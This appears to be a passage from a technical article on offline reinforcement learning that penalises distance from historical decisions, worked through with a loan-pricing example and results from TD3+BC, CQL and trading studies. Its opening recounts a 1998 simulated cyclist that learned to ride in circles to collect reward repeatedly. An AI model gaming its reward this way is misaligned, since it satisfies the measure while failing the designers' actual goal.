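Other additions to the reward can lead to unintended behaviour. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise riding away from it. The program learned to ride in circles near the starting point, collecting the reward on each lap. A potential prevents this because riding away subtracts exactly as much reward as riding towards the goal added.

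The imitation penalty depends on the action and later steps never cancel it, so it is not a difference in potentials. In the $20,000 loan example, adding it made 7% rank above 9%. Ng, Harada and Russell prove that any addition to the reward that is not a difference in potentials may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the problem. The best policy stays the same under an imitation penalty if the historical action was already the most profitable one in every state. It can also stay the same when the lender chooses from a short list of rates, since a small penalty may not change which rate ranks first.

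A designer who wants past behaviour only to guide learning could replace the penalty with a potential, for example one based on how much profit past practice earned from each state. The program might then learn faster, but the potential would not keep the final policy close to the old rates. That requires a term that changes which policy is best.

### A fixed or a moving reference

Suppose the lender sets a rate once a year. The old rate is 10%, the most profitable rate stays at 14%, and the imitation share w is 0.5. Suppose also that the program chooses each rate based only on that year's profit and penalty.

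If h stays at 10%, the program charges 12% every year and half the gap always remains. If h is instead the program's own previous rate, it charges 12%, 13%, 13.5% and 13.75%. This halves the remaining gap each year, leaving 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, of the original gap after four years. With w at 0.9, the same progress takes 27 years. A larger λ therefore keeps the program permanently closer to past behaviour when the reference is fixed, but only delays the change when the reference moves.

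Finance researchers have studied the moving case closely, with an investor's current holdings as h. *Dynamic Trading with Predictable Returns and Transaction Costs* (Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen, 2013) solves the problem for quadratic trading costs. It shows that the best new portfolio is a weighted average of the current one and an "aim" portfolio, with the same weights however far apart the two are. Its formula for a short-sighted investor has the same form as the one for w, with risk aversion in place of curvature.

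A far-sighted investor trades faster. In the lender's case, the speed depends on what the value function counts. The table assumes almost no discounting.

| What the program counts | Share of the gap closed each year | Gap left after four years |
|---|---|---|
| This year only | 50% | 6.25% |
| Future profit but not future penalties | 55% | 3.9% |
| Future profit and future penalties | 62% | 2.1% |

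A move this year also raises profit in later years, so a program that counts future profit takes a larger step. Counting future penalties as well makes the step larger still, since any distance covered now will not have to be covered later. With a moving reference, putting the penalty in the value function therefore makes the policy leave past practice *sooner*. The last row agrees with Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen's formula.

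Their aim portfolio also accounts for where the best portfolio is heading by giving more weight to signals that last than to signals that fade quickly. By the same logic, a lender with a moving reference should respond less to a competitor's one-week promotion than to a lasting change in market rates, even if both have the same effect on today's best rate and a short-sighted program would therefore treat them alike.

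Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen tested their strategy on 15 commodity futures between 1996 and 2009. After trading costs, its Sharpe ratio, a measure of return per unit of risk, was about 20% higher than that of the best short-sighted strategy. They used the same data to estimate how well their signals predict returns and to test the strategy, so the result illustrates the value of planning ahead but is a less reliable guide to what an investor would earn.

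Their cost differs from an imitation penalty because trading really does cost money, so moving slowly saves some. An imitation penalty may not correspond to any expense, in which case gradual adjustment is best only according to the penalised reward. In *Cost-Sensitive Portfolio Selection via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the reward penalises the absolute distance from the program's previous portfolio. A larger weight led to less trading and left the portfolio unchanged in more periods. A weight of 0.001 produced the most wealth. With a smaller weight, the program traded so much that transaction costs reduced its profits, so the penalty made money there by discouraging a real expense.

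Researchers can also infer the penalty for change from the speed of adjustment, as Hipp and Ojea-Ferreiro do for their simulated banks, which optimise one period at a time. In the simple quadratic case, if a short-sighted bank closes half the gap each period, then 2λ = k. If the bank plans far ahead, the same speed implies a penalty twice as large. The estimated penalty therefore depends on how far ahead the model assumes the bank plans.

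### Retraining on the system's own decisions

A designer can choose a fixed reference and still end up with a moving one. Suppose the lender trains its program on the staff's old loans at 10%, and the program charges 12%. A year later, the lender retrains it on the most recent year of records. Those records contain the program's own loans, so h is now 12% and the new policy charges 13%. Each retraining applies the same rule:

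new rate = w × (previous rate) + (1 − w) × (most profitable rate)

This is the same rule as for a moving reference, with one step per retraining. The staff's original practice loses half its remaining influence at each retraining, even though nobody has changed λ or the code.

*Performative Prediction* (2020), a study of models that influence the data they later learn from, similarly describes retraining as collecting a batch of data under one policy and then finding the best policy offline. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) proves a closely related result for a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. The prediction affects how prominently the platform shows the video, which affects how long people watch it. Each new model is then a fixed multiple of the previous one plus a contribution from the video's underlying quality. If that multiple lies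 between −1 and 1, the influence of the first model shrinks geometrically. In the lender's case, the multiple is w and the most profitable rate corresponds to quality.

Hardt also shows that two consecutive updates are enough to work out where the process will end. If the lender's rate goes from 10% to 12% and then to 13%, the second move is half the first, so w is 0.5. The remaining moves add up to one more percentage point, so the program's estimate of the best rate is 14%. An auditor could calculate this from three published rates without seeing the model. The method fails if the best rate or the strength of the pull changes between updates, as Hardt points out for his own setting.

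Keeping the old records slows the process because each new year makes up a smaller share of them. If each year adds an equal number of loans and h is the average over all of them, the program charges 12%, 12.5%, 12.75% and about 12.9%, and after four rounds 27% of the gap remains instead of 6.25%. The original practice still loses influence, so a lender that wants a permanent anchor has to store the old staff decisions separately and keep using them as h.

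The fading is good if 14% really is the best rate, because retraining then recovers profit that would have been lost under a fixed penalty. If the estimate is wrong, retraining removes the protection against that error. Each step produces new evidence at a rate slightly beyond the old ones, which could correct the mistake. But losses on loans take years to appear, so a lender that retrains every year could take several steps before the defaults from the first one arrive.

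In *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2023) deliberately change the reference policy without collecting new data. To test how much a fixed reference limits the result, they first cloned three reference policies from each of four sets of robot records: one from the best 5% of runs, one from the middle 5% and one from the worst 5%. The trained policy matched or beat its reference each time, but policies trained with the best reference did much better than those trained with the worst.

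Hu and colleagues' method repeatedly replaces the reference with the program's latest policy. For problems with a finite number of states and actions, they prove that this leads to the best policy the records cover. The proof relies on KL divergence, which rules out actions that the reference never takes. With an L2 penalty and a moving reference, the policy could instead move step by step to the action with the highest Q-value, even if nobody has ever tried it. They found that using only the moving reference was unreliable with neural networks, where small errors build up from one round to the next. In practice, they keep a second penalty tied to the original data.

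### Drift into unrecorded situations

Even a policy that stays close to h in every decision can end up in situations that the records never covered. Suppose the lender charges 10.4% where past practice was 10%, and λ is 9, so the penalty is $1.44 per application. Suppose the higher rate also drives away a few safe borrowers each quarter, so that the share of risky borrowers on the lender's books rises from 15% by one percentage point a quarter. After six quarters the share is 21%, but in the old records it was never above 20%. The penalty is still $1.44, because it depends on the distance between actions and not on how far the state has moved.

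Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Soft Behavior Regularization*, warn that, for this reason, constraining immediate actions may not be enough, especially over long horizons. They start from an exact formula for the difference in total reward between a new policy and an old one. The formula takes the *advantage* of the new policy's actions in each state, meaning how much better they are than the old policy's, and averages it over the states that the new policy visits. But the records contain only the states that the old policy visited.

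A common workaround is to use the old states anyway and subtract an allowance for the error. With ε (epsilon) as the largest average advantage in any state, the allowance in each state is

2γε / (1 − γ) × (probability that the two policies act differently)

With γ at 0.99, the fraction equals 198ε. If the policies differ in only 1% of decisions, the allowance is 1.98ε. The advantage cannot exceed ε, so the formula cannot guarantee any improvement. This is a worst case, and most small changes do far less damage, but choosing similar actions does not by itself rule it out.

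Xu and colleagues' response is to estimate how often the new policy would visit each recorded state compared with the old one, and to vary the strength of the penalty accordingly. Their method matched or beat the leading alternatives on simulated robots. However, the pull is weakest in states that the new policy visits much more often than the old one did, and some of those may be states with few records. Nor can the estimate cover states that are missing from the records altogether. (A designer can also penalise unfamiliar states directly.)

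Moving the penalty does not solve the problem either. BRAC and ReBRAC both train on recorded states, whether they penalise the policy, the value target or both, so they never train the program to stay close to past behaviour in other states. Once a fifth of the lender's borrowers are risky and the share is still rising, h(s) is an extrapolation, because no one at the lender has ever had to set a rate in that situation. The program may then incur no penalty for a rate that matches this guess.

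## How strong should the pull towards history be?

For a lender that cared only about profit and had exact profit estimates, the best penalty weight would be zero. But estimates fitted to a fixed set of loans contain errors, so some pull towards past practice can raise the profit the lender actually earns. The right strength depends on how large the errors are and how good past practice was.

### Why the search finds errors

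Suppose a lender knows from thousands of loans that its old rate earns $600 per application. It is also considering five rates that it has hardly ever charged. Each would earn $580, but the lender's estimates of these earnings contain independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of $50. The highest of the five estimates averages about $638 and exceeds $600 in 88% of cases. A program that picks the rate with the highest estimate will therefore usually replace the old rate with one that looks better but earns $20 less per application.

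If the standard deviation were $5 instead of $50, the program would almost never make this mistake. Errors are largest where there are few records, so the highest estimates are often for rates nobody has tried. Fujimoto and Gu describe the same problem in offline reinforcement learning.

In a sequence of decisions, the overestimates add up because the critic's target includes the estimated value of the next action, which the policy chose for its high estimate. If this inflates the value of every later decision by $58, as in the example, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, today's action is overvalued by $522. An offline program cannot correct this error by trying its actions.

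### The best imitation share

Let m be the rate that would really earn the most. The program's estimate of it, a*, equals m plus an error with mean zero and variance v, and the historical rate h lies a distance d from m. The program charges the weighted average (1 − w)a* + w·h, so it misses m by (1 − w) times the error plus w times the gap between h and m. The average squared miss is

(1 − w)²v + w²d²

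More imitation shrinks the first term, which comes from bad estimates, and enlarges the second, which comes from bad past practice. The sum is smallest when (1 − w)v = w·d², which gives

w = v / (v + d²)

In the running example, the old rate is 10% and the best rate is 14%, so d is 4. When k is 2, each squared percentage point of distance from the best rate costs $1 per application.

| Error variance v | Best share w | Loss with no imitation | Loss with pure copying | Loss at the best w |
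|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.5 | $16 | $16 | $8 |
| 4 | 0.2 | $4 | $16 | $3.20 |

When v is 16, the estimate is typically as far from the best rate as the old rate is, and setting the rate halfway between them halves the loss. When v is 4, the best penalty saves only 80 cents. By the closed-form solution for a single decision, the best λ is kv/(2d²), which is 1 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

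Small mistakes in w cost little. When v is 4, setting w to 0.3 loses $3.40, only 20 cents more than the best value of w. Any w below twice the best value loses less than having no penalty at all. But setting w to 0.75 loses $9.25, more than double the loss without a penalty.

The formula assumes that the estimated best rate is as likely to be too high as too low. In practice, selection tends to push the estimate away from the old rate, towards rates with few past records. If the estimate overshoots by two points on average and v is still 4, the same calculation gives a best share of 0.4 instead of 0.2.

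### TD3+BC and the scale of profit

In 2021, TD3+BC showed how much a single squared penalty could achieve, and many later methods build on it. Fujimoto and Gu noticed that the balance between value and imitation depends heavily on the size of Q. Their actions lie between −1 and 1, so the squared distance for each part of an action is at most 4, but Q can be any size, depending on the units of the reward. They therefore set

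weight on Q = α / (average absolute value of Q)

with α at 2.5. In the notation used here, this makes λ equal to the average absolute Q divided by α. If a lender switches its accounts from dollars to cents, Q and λ both become 100 times larger and the policy stays the same. With a fixed λ, the switch would make the penalty 100 times weaker relative to profit.

Even with this scaling, adding a constant to profit changes the strength of the pull towards history. Suppose that Q averages $600 and that the lender rescales rates between 5% and 15% to run from −1 to 1. An α of 2.5 then gives a λ of 9.6 per squared percentage point and, with k at 2, an imitation share of 0.91. If the lender starts crediting every application with another $600 whatever the rate, λ doubles and the share rises to 0.95, although the best rate has not changed. This happens because λ is proportional to the average size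 of Q, which includes profit that does not depend on the rate. A default α that works well for robots can therefore make a pricing policy copy history almost entirely.

Fujimoto and Gu tested the method on D4RL, a public collection of recorded behaviour, mostly from simulated robots. They used 15 datasets, covering three robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d) and five kinds of record:

- random actions
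- "medium" records from a partly trained policy
- "medium-replay" records gathered while training that policy
- "medium-expert" records, which mix medium and expert behaviour
- expert records

On each dataset, a score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. With five training runs per dataset, TD3+BC scored a total of 979.3 across the datasets, compared with 595.3 for behaviour cloning. Fisher-BRC, a more complex method, scored 974.6 but took more than three times as long to train.

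How much TD3+BC improved on cloning depended on the data. On expert HalfCheetah data, TD3+BC scored 105.7 and cloning 105.2, so there was little left to gain. On medium Hopper data, TD3+BC scored 99.5 and cloning 30.0. But on random HalfCheetah data, TD3+BC scored only 10.2, while Fisher-BRC reached 32.2. Random actions are a poor guide to good ones, so d is large and a strong pull hurts performance. When Fujimoto and Gu removed the imitation term, performance was poor except on some of the random datasets.

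They also varied α from 1 to 4. Values of 2 and 3 performed almost identically, but scores on some tasks began to fall at 1, where imitation is stronger, and at 4, where it is weaker. A single setting therefore worked reasonably well across these 15 datasets, though the data all came from three similar robots.

Scores also varied a lot around the averages. The same trained policy could do well in one attempt at a task and badly in the next, and scores swung between evaluations near the end of training. Policies that learned through live practice were much steadier. A lender that deploys a single policy should therefore be wary of relying on its average score.

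### What the pull costs

*Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* proves that if the recorded action is not the best one, any finite weight on Q leaves the trained policy strictly worse than the best policy. The value function is flat at the best action, so a small step towards the recorded action barely lowers the value but still reduces the penalty. Training therefore cannot converge to the best action. The paper proves similar results for KL divergence and for a form of imitation that favours better recorded actions.

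The result for squared distance has exceptions. The penalty pulls towards the average recorded action, so it does no harm if staff charged half of a group 13% and the other half 15%, and the best rate is 14%. The proof also requires the value function to be flat at the best action. If the law caps the rate at 12% and profit would keep rising above that rate, the program may still charge 12% under a light penalty.

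The paper illustrates the theorem with a one-step task in which each action is a pair of numbers. The true value of an action a is −‖a‖², so the best action is [0, 0], but the program learns from 10,000 actions scattered around [2, 2]. With all three kinds of imitation, the policy settled between the two points. It came closest to [0, 0] with the kind that favours better actions.

The theorem compares the penalised policy with one that already knows the best action, so it accounts for the harm of imitation but not its benefit. In the test, the value function is a simple parabola that a program should be able to learn accurately from 10,000 actions. The error variance v is then close to zero while d² is 8, so the best imitation share is almost zero. A lender with records of only a few loans would have a larger error variance, so its best imitation share would be higher.

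The paper's remedy, *proximal action replacement*, changes what the policy imitates. From halfway through training, the program compares each recorded action with the action of a slowly updated copy of the policy, and uses as the target whichever lies closer to the direction in which estimated value rises fastest. When it uses the copy's action, it gives that action less weight if its estimated value is unusual for the state. It does this because the critic's smallest achievable error can grow with the squared distance between the learned policy and the behaviour policy, as the paper also proves.

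Adding the remedy to TD3+BC raised the score on medium-expert Hopper data from 98.0 to 111.6, and the average over nine robot datasets from 75.3 to 87.7. Discarding recorded actions that pointed in the wrong direction, without replacing them, raised the average only to 78.7. Replacing actions without the caution about unusual values gave an average of 74.3, slightly below plain TD3+BC.

These comparisons used TD3+BC's standard settings. The slowly updated copy is usually close to the current policy, so imitating it exerts little pull. Some of the improvement may therefore come from weaker imitation rather than better targets. The remedy also has its own setting, which the researchers varied with the type of robot data. A lender would not have such convenient labels for its loans.

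In *SelfBC*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of weakening the pull by training a series of policies, each with TD3+BC's penalty multiplied by a smaller number. As the penalty shrank, the policies moved steadily further from the recorded actions, while their scores first rose and then fell. The squared-miss formula predicts this pattern. Less imitation helps at first because the policy copies fewer bad decisions, but eventually errors in the value estimates do more harm than the old decisions did.

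The best point on this curve depends on the quality of the records. Asadulaev, Karray and Takac (2025), in *Expert or Not?*, trained TD3+BC with 12 values of α. As imitation weakened, scores improved on low-quality data but stayed the same or fell on high-quality data. When past practice is good, d is small and copying it sacrifices little reward.

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to have the policy imitate a moving reference, a running average of its earlier versions, starting from a policy trained with an ordinary penalty. This raised the average score over 12 datasets from 82.7 to 94.1, but they had to tune how quickly the reference updated. Fast updates let the policy drift so far from the records that its score fell, and very slow updates delayed learning.

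Chen and Chen (2025), in *Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also argue for a mild pull. They show theoretically that stronger constraints widen the gap between learned and true values and reduce performance. However, their method includes the squared penalty in the value target, so part of the gap is there by design, because the learned values include penalties that the true values leave out. The result is therefore less relevant to methods that penalise only the policy.

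### Ways of setting the weight

The simplest approach is to train with several fixed weights and keep the best one. *One-Step Generative Policies with Q-Learning* (2025) describes a search over powers of ten, starting at 1, followed by a finer search for each task. The best weight varied greatly between tasks. A fixed weight is easy to explain and audit, but the search usually requires running every candidate policy in a simulator.

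Beeson and Montana (2022), in *Improving TD3-BC*, start with a strong pull towards past behaviour and weaken it later. They reason that a critic must learn accurate values near the recorded actions before it can judge more distant ones. After a million training steps, they froze the critic to stop overestimation from returning, divided the penalty weight by five and trained the policy for another 250,000 steps. The score on medium Hopper data rose from 56.6 to 100.1. They left the weight unchanged on three of the 12 datasets, all containing expert behaviour. They acknowledge that the results are sensitive to the size of the cut.

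Other schedules remove the pull completely, usually once the program can practise. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of robot-control models, keeps the weight constant for 100,000 steps and then lowers it linearly to zero over the next 200,000. *ANCHOR* (2026) compares starting weights for a similar schedule. A larger starting weight made learning more stable on simulated kitchen and pen-handling tasks but worsened both measures of performance in a large maze.

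Lowering the weight makes sense when new evidence arrives. If v is inversely proportional to the number of informative loans, four times as many loans would cut v from 16 to 4 and the best imitation share from 0.5 to 0.2. Training for longer on the same file may improve the critic's fit but does not reduce the noise in the file, so a purely offline program has little reason to lower the weight to zero.

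*Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trains a second neural network to set the penalty's weight in each state. The weight rises where the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one exceeds a limit, and falls where it is below the limit. The limit is tight at first and loosens during training. The method also applies the penalty only to the more successful records. Together, these changes raised TD3+BC's total over 12 robot datasets from 1000.8 to 1116.7. In a separate comparison, weights that varied by state outperformed a single fixed weight.

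This allows a lender to stay close to past practice for unusual applicants while changing rates for common ones. But the gap between the policy's rate and the old one does not directly measure how much evidence supports the new rate. A policy can match past practice for a rare type of applicant because it has learned nothing about them, and the rule would then weaken the pull.

**A limit on average deviation.** A designer can also choose how far the policy may move and let the program find λ. If D is the largest acceptable average squared deviation, the program repeatedly updates

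λ ← λ + η × (current average squared deviation − D)

and resets λ to zero whenever it would become negative. Here η (eta) is a small step size. This λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a price on deviation that rises until the policy meets the limit. Luo and colleagues' rule works in a similar way but sets a separate price in each state.

Suppose a lender has two equally large groups that used to pay 10%. Their best rates are 14% and 12%, k is 2 for both, and D is 1. The multiplier λ settles at about 2.16, and the lender charges about 11.3% and 10.6%. The first group's rate moves further because the lender gains more by changing it. If the lender recorded profit in cents, λ would be 100 times larger but the rates would not change. Managers can discuss a typical deviation of one percentage point more easily than a λ of 2.16.

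The drawback is that the program uses its full allowance even when there is almost nothing to gain. For a single group whose best rate is 14% but whose profit is nearly flat (k = 0.02), the limit still permits a full one-point increase, which adds only 7 cents of estimated profit. A fixed λ of 3 would move the rate by about 0.01 points. A limit on average deviation is therefore easier to choose than a penalty weight, but less sensitive to how much a change is worth.

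In *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) let the program learn the balance between value and imitation during training. The program takes a small training step with the current balance, then adjusts the balance to improve the result of that step, with extra penalties for sudden changes in estimated value or imitation. They used the same configuration on 39 datasets. On 18 robot-movement datasets, their method averaged 82.1, compared with 81.2 for ReBRAC, whose weights the researchers tuned for each dataset, and 70.7 for TD3+BC. The TD3+BC figure may be a little low, since three of its Walker2d scores exactly repeat those for Hopper. On a set of harder mazes, their method scored 74.5 and ReBRAC 76.8.

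The method has the advantage of avoiding a separate search for every dataset. But it still evaluates the balance using the critic's estimates, and errors in those estimates are the reason for having a penalty.

Nine robot datasets appear in all of these comparisons, so each method's scores can be averaged across them. All the scores below come from a later version of the data than Fujimoto and Gu used in their original test. TD3+BC scores 59.3 on the later medium Hopper data, compared with 99.5 on the original.

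| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| TD3+BC with its standard weight | 75.3 |
| Proximal action replacement, *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* | 87.7 |
| Weight reduced late in training, Beeson and Montana | 87.8 |
| ReBRAC, with weights tuned for each dataset | 88.5 |
| Weight for each state, Luo and colleagues | 89.1 |
| Moving reference, Liu and colleagues | 89.3 |
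| Weight learned during training, Tan and colleagues | 90.6 |

The newer methods all beat TD3+BC by at least 12 points, but their scores are within three points of one another. Combining proximal action replacement with Luo and colleagues' method gives 90.9. For proximal action replacement, the late reduction, the state-dependent weight and the moving reference, about two thirds or more of the gain comes from two datasets, medium and medium-replay Hopper. TD3+BC's usual pull was probably much too strong there, and several ways of weakening it worked about equally well. The table is therefore better evidence for weakening the pull than for any particular way of doing so.

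A method can also score highly without an imitation penalty. EDAC, which uses several critics and lowers its value estimates where they disagree, averages 93.5 on the same nine datasets, according to the scores that Liu and colleagues list. At least on these tasks, allowing for uncertainty in the value estimates worked better than using distance from past behaviour as a proxy for that uncertainty.

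### Choosing without live trials

A lender cannot choose λ by maximising estimated profit, because weakening the penalty never lowers the estimated profit of the best available policy. This method would always favour a λ of zero, however inaccurate the estimates were. Beeson and Montana acknowledge a related problem with much of the published research, which reports results for settings tuned separately on each task. They consider such tuning unrealistic when live trials are limited or impossible.

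Alternatively, the lender can split the loans at random into two halves, train policies with several values of λ on the first, and compare them using a profit model fitted only to the second. An error that makes 16% look attractive in the first half is unlikely to recur in the second. If the errors in the two halves are independent, errors in the second model add the same amount to every policy's average squared miss, so on average the comparison favours the right imitation share for a file the size of the first half.

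That share will be somewhat too high for a policy trained on the whole file. If v is 4 with all the loans, it is about 8 with half of them. With d at 4, the test would then give a share of 0.33 instead of 0.2. Because the best λ is proportional to v, the lender can correct the share by halving λ, here from 0.5 to 0.25, before training the final policy. It can also reduce the error by training on more of the file and testing on less.

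A lender can also estimate the best share directly. Although d is unknown, the squared gap between the estimated best rate and the old one averages v + d². The formula for w therefore becomes

w = v / (average squared gap)

To estimate v, the lender can draw many samples from its own loans, allowing the same loan to appear more than once, and refit the profit model to each sample. Suppose the estimated best rate has a standard deviation of two points across these samples, so v is 4, and the average squared gap from the old rates is 20. The best share is then 0.2. If k is 2, λ is 0.25.

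The lender can also use past loans to test a new policy without relying on a profit model. It finds loans where staff charged roughly what the new policy would have charged, and gives more weight to the kinds of loan the new policy would make more often. This test uses actual repayments and defaults, but it works only if staff charged similar applicants different rates and the lender can estimate how often they chose each rate. Few old loans will match a policy that departs far from past practice, so the test is least precise for these policies, which need testing most.

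Measures of data quality offer a rougher guide. Asadulaev and colleagues calculate how far recorded actions differ from random ones, taking into account how valuable the random actions would have been. The calculation requires no live trials and much less computation than training a full policy. Across their robot datasets, it predicted the combined performance of several learning methods better than simpler measures such as average reward did. A high score is a reason to trust past practice more, but it does not by itself determine λ, because a lender's old rates could be much better than random and still be four points away from the best ones.

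None of these checks can detect an error that affects the whole file. Suppose staff charged higher rates to applicants they sensed would accept them anyway, and did not record why. High rates would then seem less likely to drive customers away than they really are, both in each half of the file and in every new sample drawn from it. The estimated best rate would be too high but appear precise, so the calculation would give a λ that is too small.

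## What has been found where profit is the objective?

No published pricing, lending or investment system appears to use exactly profit minus the squared distance from recorded decisions as its reward, although firms may use one privately. The closest studies combine profit with past behaviour in other ways. Some make the program more cautious about prices missing from the records, and others have it copy an existing strategy before it learns to earn more. Their profit figures come from demand models, simulators or *backtests*, which apply a strategy to old market prices. None measured what a policy earned from real customers or trades.

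### Loan prices close to the recorded ones

Khraishi and Okhrati trained their loan-pricing policy on about 200,000 applications that a US online car lender had approved. They used *conservative Q-learning* (CQL), which builds caution into the value function. During training, the program lowers the estimated value, Q, of rates drawn at random or from its current policy, and raises Q for rates the lender actually quoted. It pushes the highest estimates down hardest. Other things equal, it pushes an estimate down about seven times as hard as one two units lower. An L2 penalty grows with the distance between the new rate and the old one, whereas CQL's caution depends on whether the records contain the new rate.

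The policy lowered the average rate from 6.8% to 5.9% and raised expected profit by about 21% compared with the lender's own prices. Its rates differed from the old ones by less than 15% on average. They averaged 28% below the old rates for applicants who had turned those down and 5% below for applicants who had accepted. The program had no information about who had accepted, so it must have learned from the records which kinds of applicant were sensitive to price.

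Khraishi and Okhrati compared this policy with a standard price optimiser, which fits a model of acceptance and charges each applicant the rate with the highest predicted profit, with no penalty for departing from past rates. The optimiser's rates differed from the old ones by 24% on average and raised expected profit by 34%, 13 points more than the CQL policy did. That estimate came from a logistic regression, the same kind of model used to set the optimiser's prices. With other acceptance models, which predicted customers' decisions about equally well, the optimiser's result ranged from a 7% loss to a 34% gain and averaged a 12.6% gain. CQL's gain ranged from 5% to 24% and averaged 13%. Across these models, staying closer to the old rates therefore did not reduce the average gain, and it avoided the loss.

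They also simulated customers for the lender's California applications so that they knew the best possible profit. The table shows what share of that profit each policy earned.

| How simulated customers respond to price | Old prices | CQL | Price optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the optimiser assumes | 74.5% | 90.7% | 99.8% |
| Price effect varies with each feature | 72.6% | 87.2% | 95.2% |
| Differently in each customer segment | 57.4% | 86.1% | 83.4% |
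| Differently over time | 88.1% | 92.1% | 91.2% |
| According to a neural network | 76.9% | 84.0% | 83.1% |

Caution lost 8 or 9 points when the optimiser's assumptions were right or nearly right, and gained 1 to 3 points when they were wrong. The gain was modest, but CQL achieved it with smaller price changes, about 16% on average compared with 23% to 26%.

The first row also provides a rough check of the single-decision parabola formula. The optimiser's prices in that row are almost exactly the best ones, and they lie 24% from the old prices. CQL moved 16%, or two thirds of that distance, which corresponds to an imitation share of one third. Under the formula, such a policy would achieve 89% of the possible gain, but CQL achieved about 64%. Profit curves are not exact parabolas, and CQL did not move every applicant's rate two thirds of the way to the best one. The average distance from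 past prices is therefore a poor guide to how much profit a policy has given up.

In the study's one test of the penalty's strength, Khraishi and Okhrati varied CQL's weight. With the weight close to zero, the program quoted rates far from the old ones and failed to learn an effective policy. Profit improved dramatically as they raised the weight. This is good evidence that some caution can be necessary, but they do not report a weight above which profit began to fall. The price optimiser, however, did well under several demand models with no such penalty. The need for caution therefore depends partly on how the program estimates profit. A simple acceptance model may be safer to optimise than a neural network's value function.

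Khraishi and Okhrati graded each loan separately and did not model how today's rates affect later applicants. Their results therefore concern single decisions, even though the training method can handle sequences.

### When nobody has charged the best price

Old records may not contain the price that would earn the most. Bian, Wang and Qi (2024), in *A Tale of Two Cities*, study this problem for a seller with limited stock, such as an airline. Their only assumption about the demand curve is that demand never rises when the price does.

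Suppose a shop sells 80 units a day at $6 and 60 at $8, taking in $480 at either price, and has never charged $7. At $7 it would sell between 60 and 80 units and take in between $420 and $560. A *pessimistic* seller compares the worst cases and keeps an old price, because at $7 the shop might sell only as many units as at $8 and earn less on each. Bian and colleagues prove that their pessimistic rule never chooses an untried price if the records contain a higher price that sets the lower limit on demand.

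Their other rule, which they call *opportunistic*, minimises the largest possible regret, meaning the revenue lost by not making the best choice. A shop could lose $80 by keeping its old price and $60 by switching to $7, so an opportunistic shop switches.

Further sales records at the old prices of $6 and $8 would make the two limits more precise but would not close the gap between them. The argument for weakening the penalty for departing from past behaviour as records accumulate therefore fails if the new records contain only those prices.

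Bian and colleagues tested the rules on simulated sales of 15 units at prices from 1 to 10, with only 50 past selling seasons to learn from. In three scenarios they left some prices out of the records. In a fourth, the past seller charged about half the best price. They compared their rules with three existing methods: CQL, *batch-constrained Q-learning* (which chooses among prices drawn from an estimate of past practice) and a standard pessimistic method. The existing methods never chose a missing price, but the opportunistic rule did in almost every scenario. It also usually earned the most revenue, especially when the past seller had charged too little.

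They also used records of 179 flights between New York and Charlotte. They treated a fare of $757, which appeared only twice, as if nobody had ever charged it. The opportunistic rule again earned the most, followed by CQL, and the standard pessimistic method earned the least. They estimated revenue with a demand model fitted to the same records, so the test does not show what passengers would have paid.

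The results do not carry over directly to an L2 penalty, which Bian and colleagues did not test. An L2 penalty pulls towards the average past price, so it can allow a new price between two old ones, such as $7, which CQL would discourage. But it also penalises a move from half the best price to the best price, however strong the evidence for it. In the first three scenarios, the simulated seller had picked at random among the recorded prices, so staying close to its behaviour could keep a program near the evidence without passing on any commercial judgement.

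The opportunistic rule can also lose money. In an example from Bian and colleagues, the limits on demand are so wide that this rule chooses an untried price, while the pessimistic rule correctly keeps the old one.

### Copying a strategy before improving on it

Two trading studies use imitation learning before reinforcement learning. Of the two, *AllocFlow* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the method more like an L2 penalty. Its system trades 20 cryptocurrency futures every hour and can bet on each price rising or falling. It first learns to reproduce the past allocations of a rule-based strategy, the teacher, which used only the information available at the time. It then generates eight portfolios for each of many past hours and learns to favour those with the best return relative to risk over the next 24 hours.

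During this second stage, a penalty keeps the policy near a frozen copy of the imitation model. The system builds each portfolio from random noise in small steps, and the penalty is proportional to the squared distance between the new policy's average steps and the copy's. It is applied in the policy's training rather than in the reward, and it compares steps rather than finished portfolios. A further term favours steps to which the frozen copy assigns a higher probability than the current policy does.

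The table gives results after trading fees for November 2024 to December 2025. *Drawdown* is the largest fall from a peak in cumulative returns.

| Policy | Annual return | Largest drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 33.9% | 19.6% |
| Imitation alone | 27.8% | 29.1% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 51.4% | 12.8% |

A policy trained only to imitate its teacher strategy did worse than the teacher, because its remaining errors in matching the teacher's allocations lowered returns and increased risk. Learning from returns more than made up for this, and the resulting policy did well again in the first half of 2026.

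These are backtests at real market prices, with a fee of 0.05% on every trade. The final policy trades nearly twice the account's value each day, so fees come to about 36% of that value a year. If each trade cost another 0.05%, for example because the system's own orders moved prices, the annual return would fall from 51% to about 15%. Wang and colleagues argue that their fee is conservative because it matches the highest standard fee among major exchanges and the gap between buying and selling prices is typically very small, but they assume that the system's trades do not move prices.

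The system lost 75% a year when trained by reinforcement learning from a random start, without the imitation stage or the penalty. No reported run began with imitation and then dropped the penalty, so the benefit could come entirely from starting with imitation.

A side experiment by Wang and colleagues provides a little evidence about how the strength of the penalty affects the results. They started from the same imitation model but used a simpler training method, with a penalty on the absolute distance from the imitated portfolio. Three runs differ only in the balance between this penalty and the reward. In the table, the *Calmar ratio* is annual return divided by the largest drawdown, and *turnover* is the amount traded each day as a multiple of the account.

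| Penalty weight ÷ reward weight | Calmar ratio | Daily turnover |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.14 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 3.59 |
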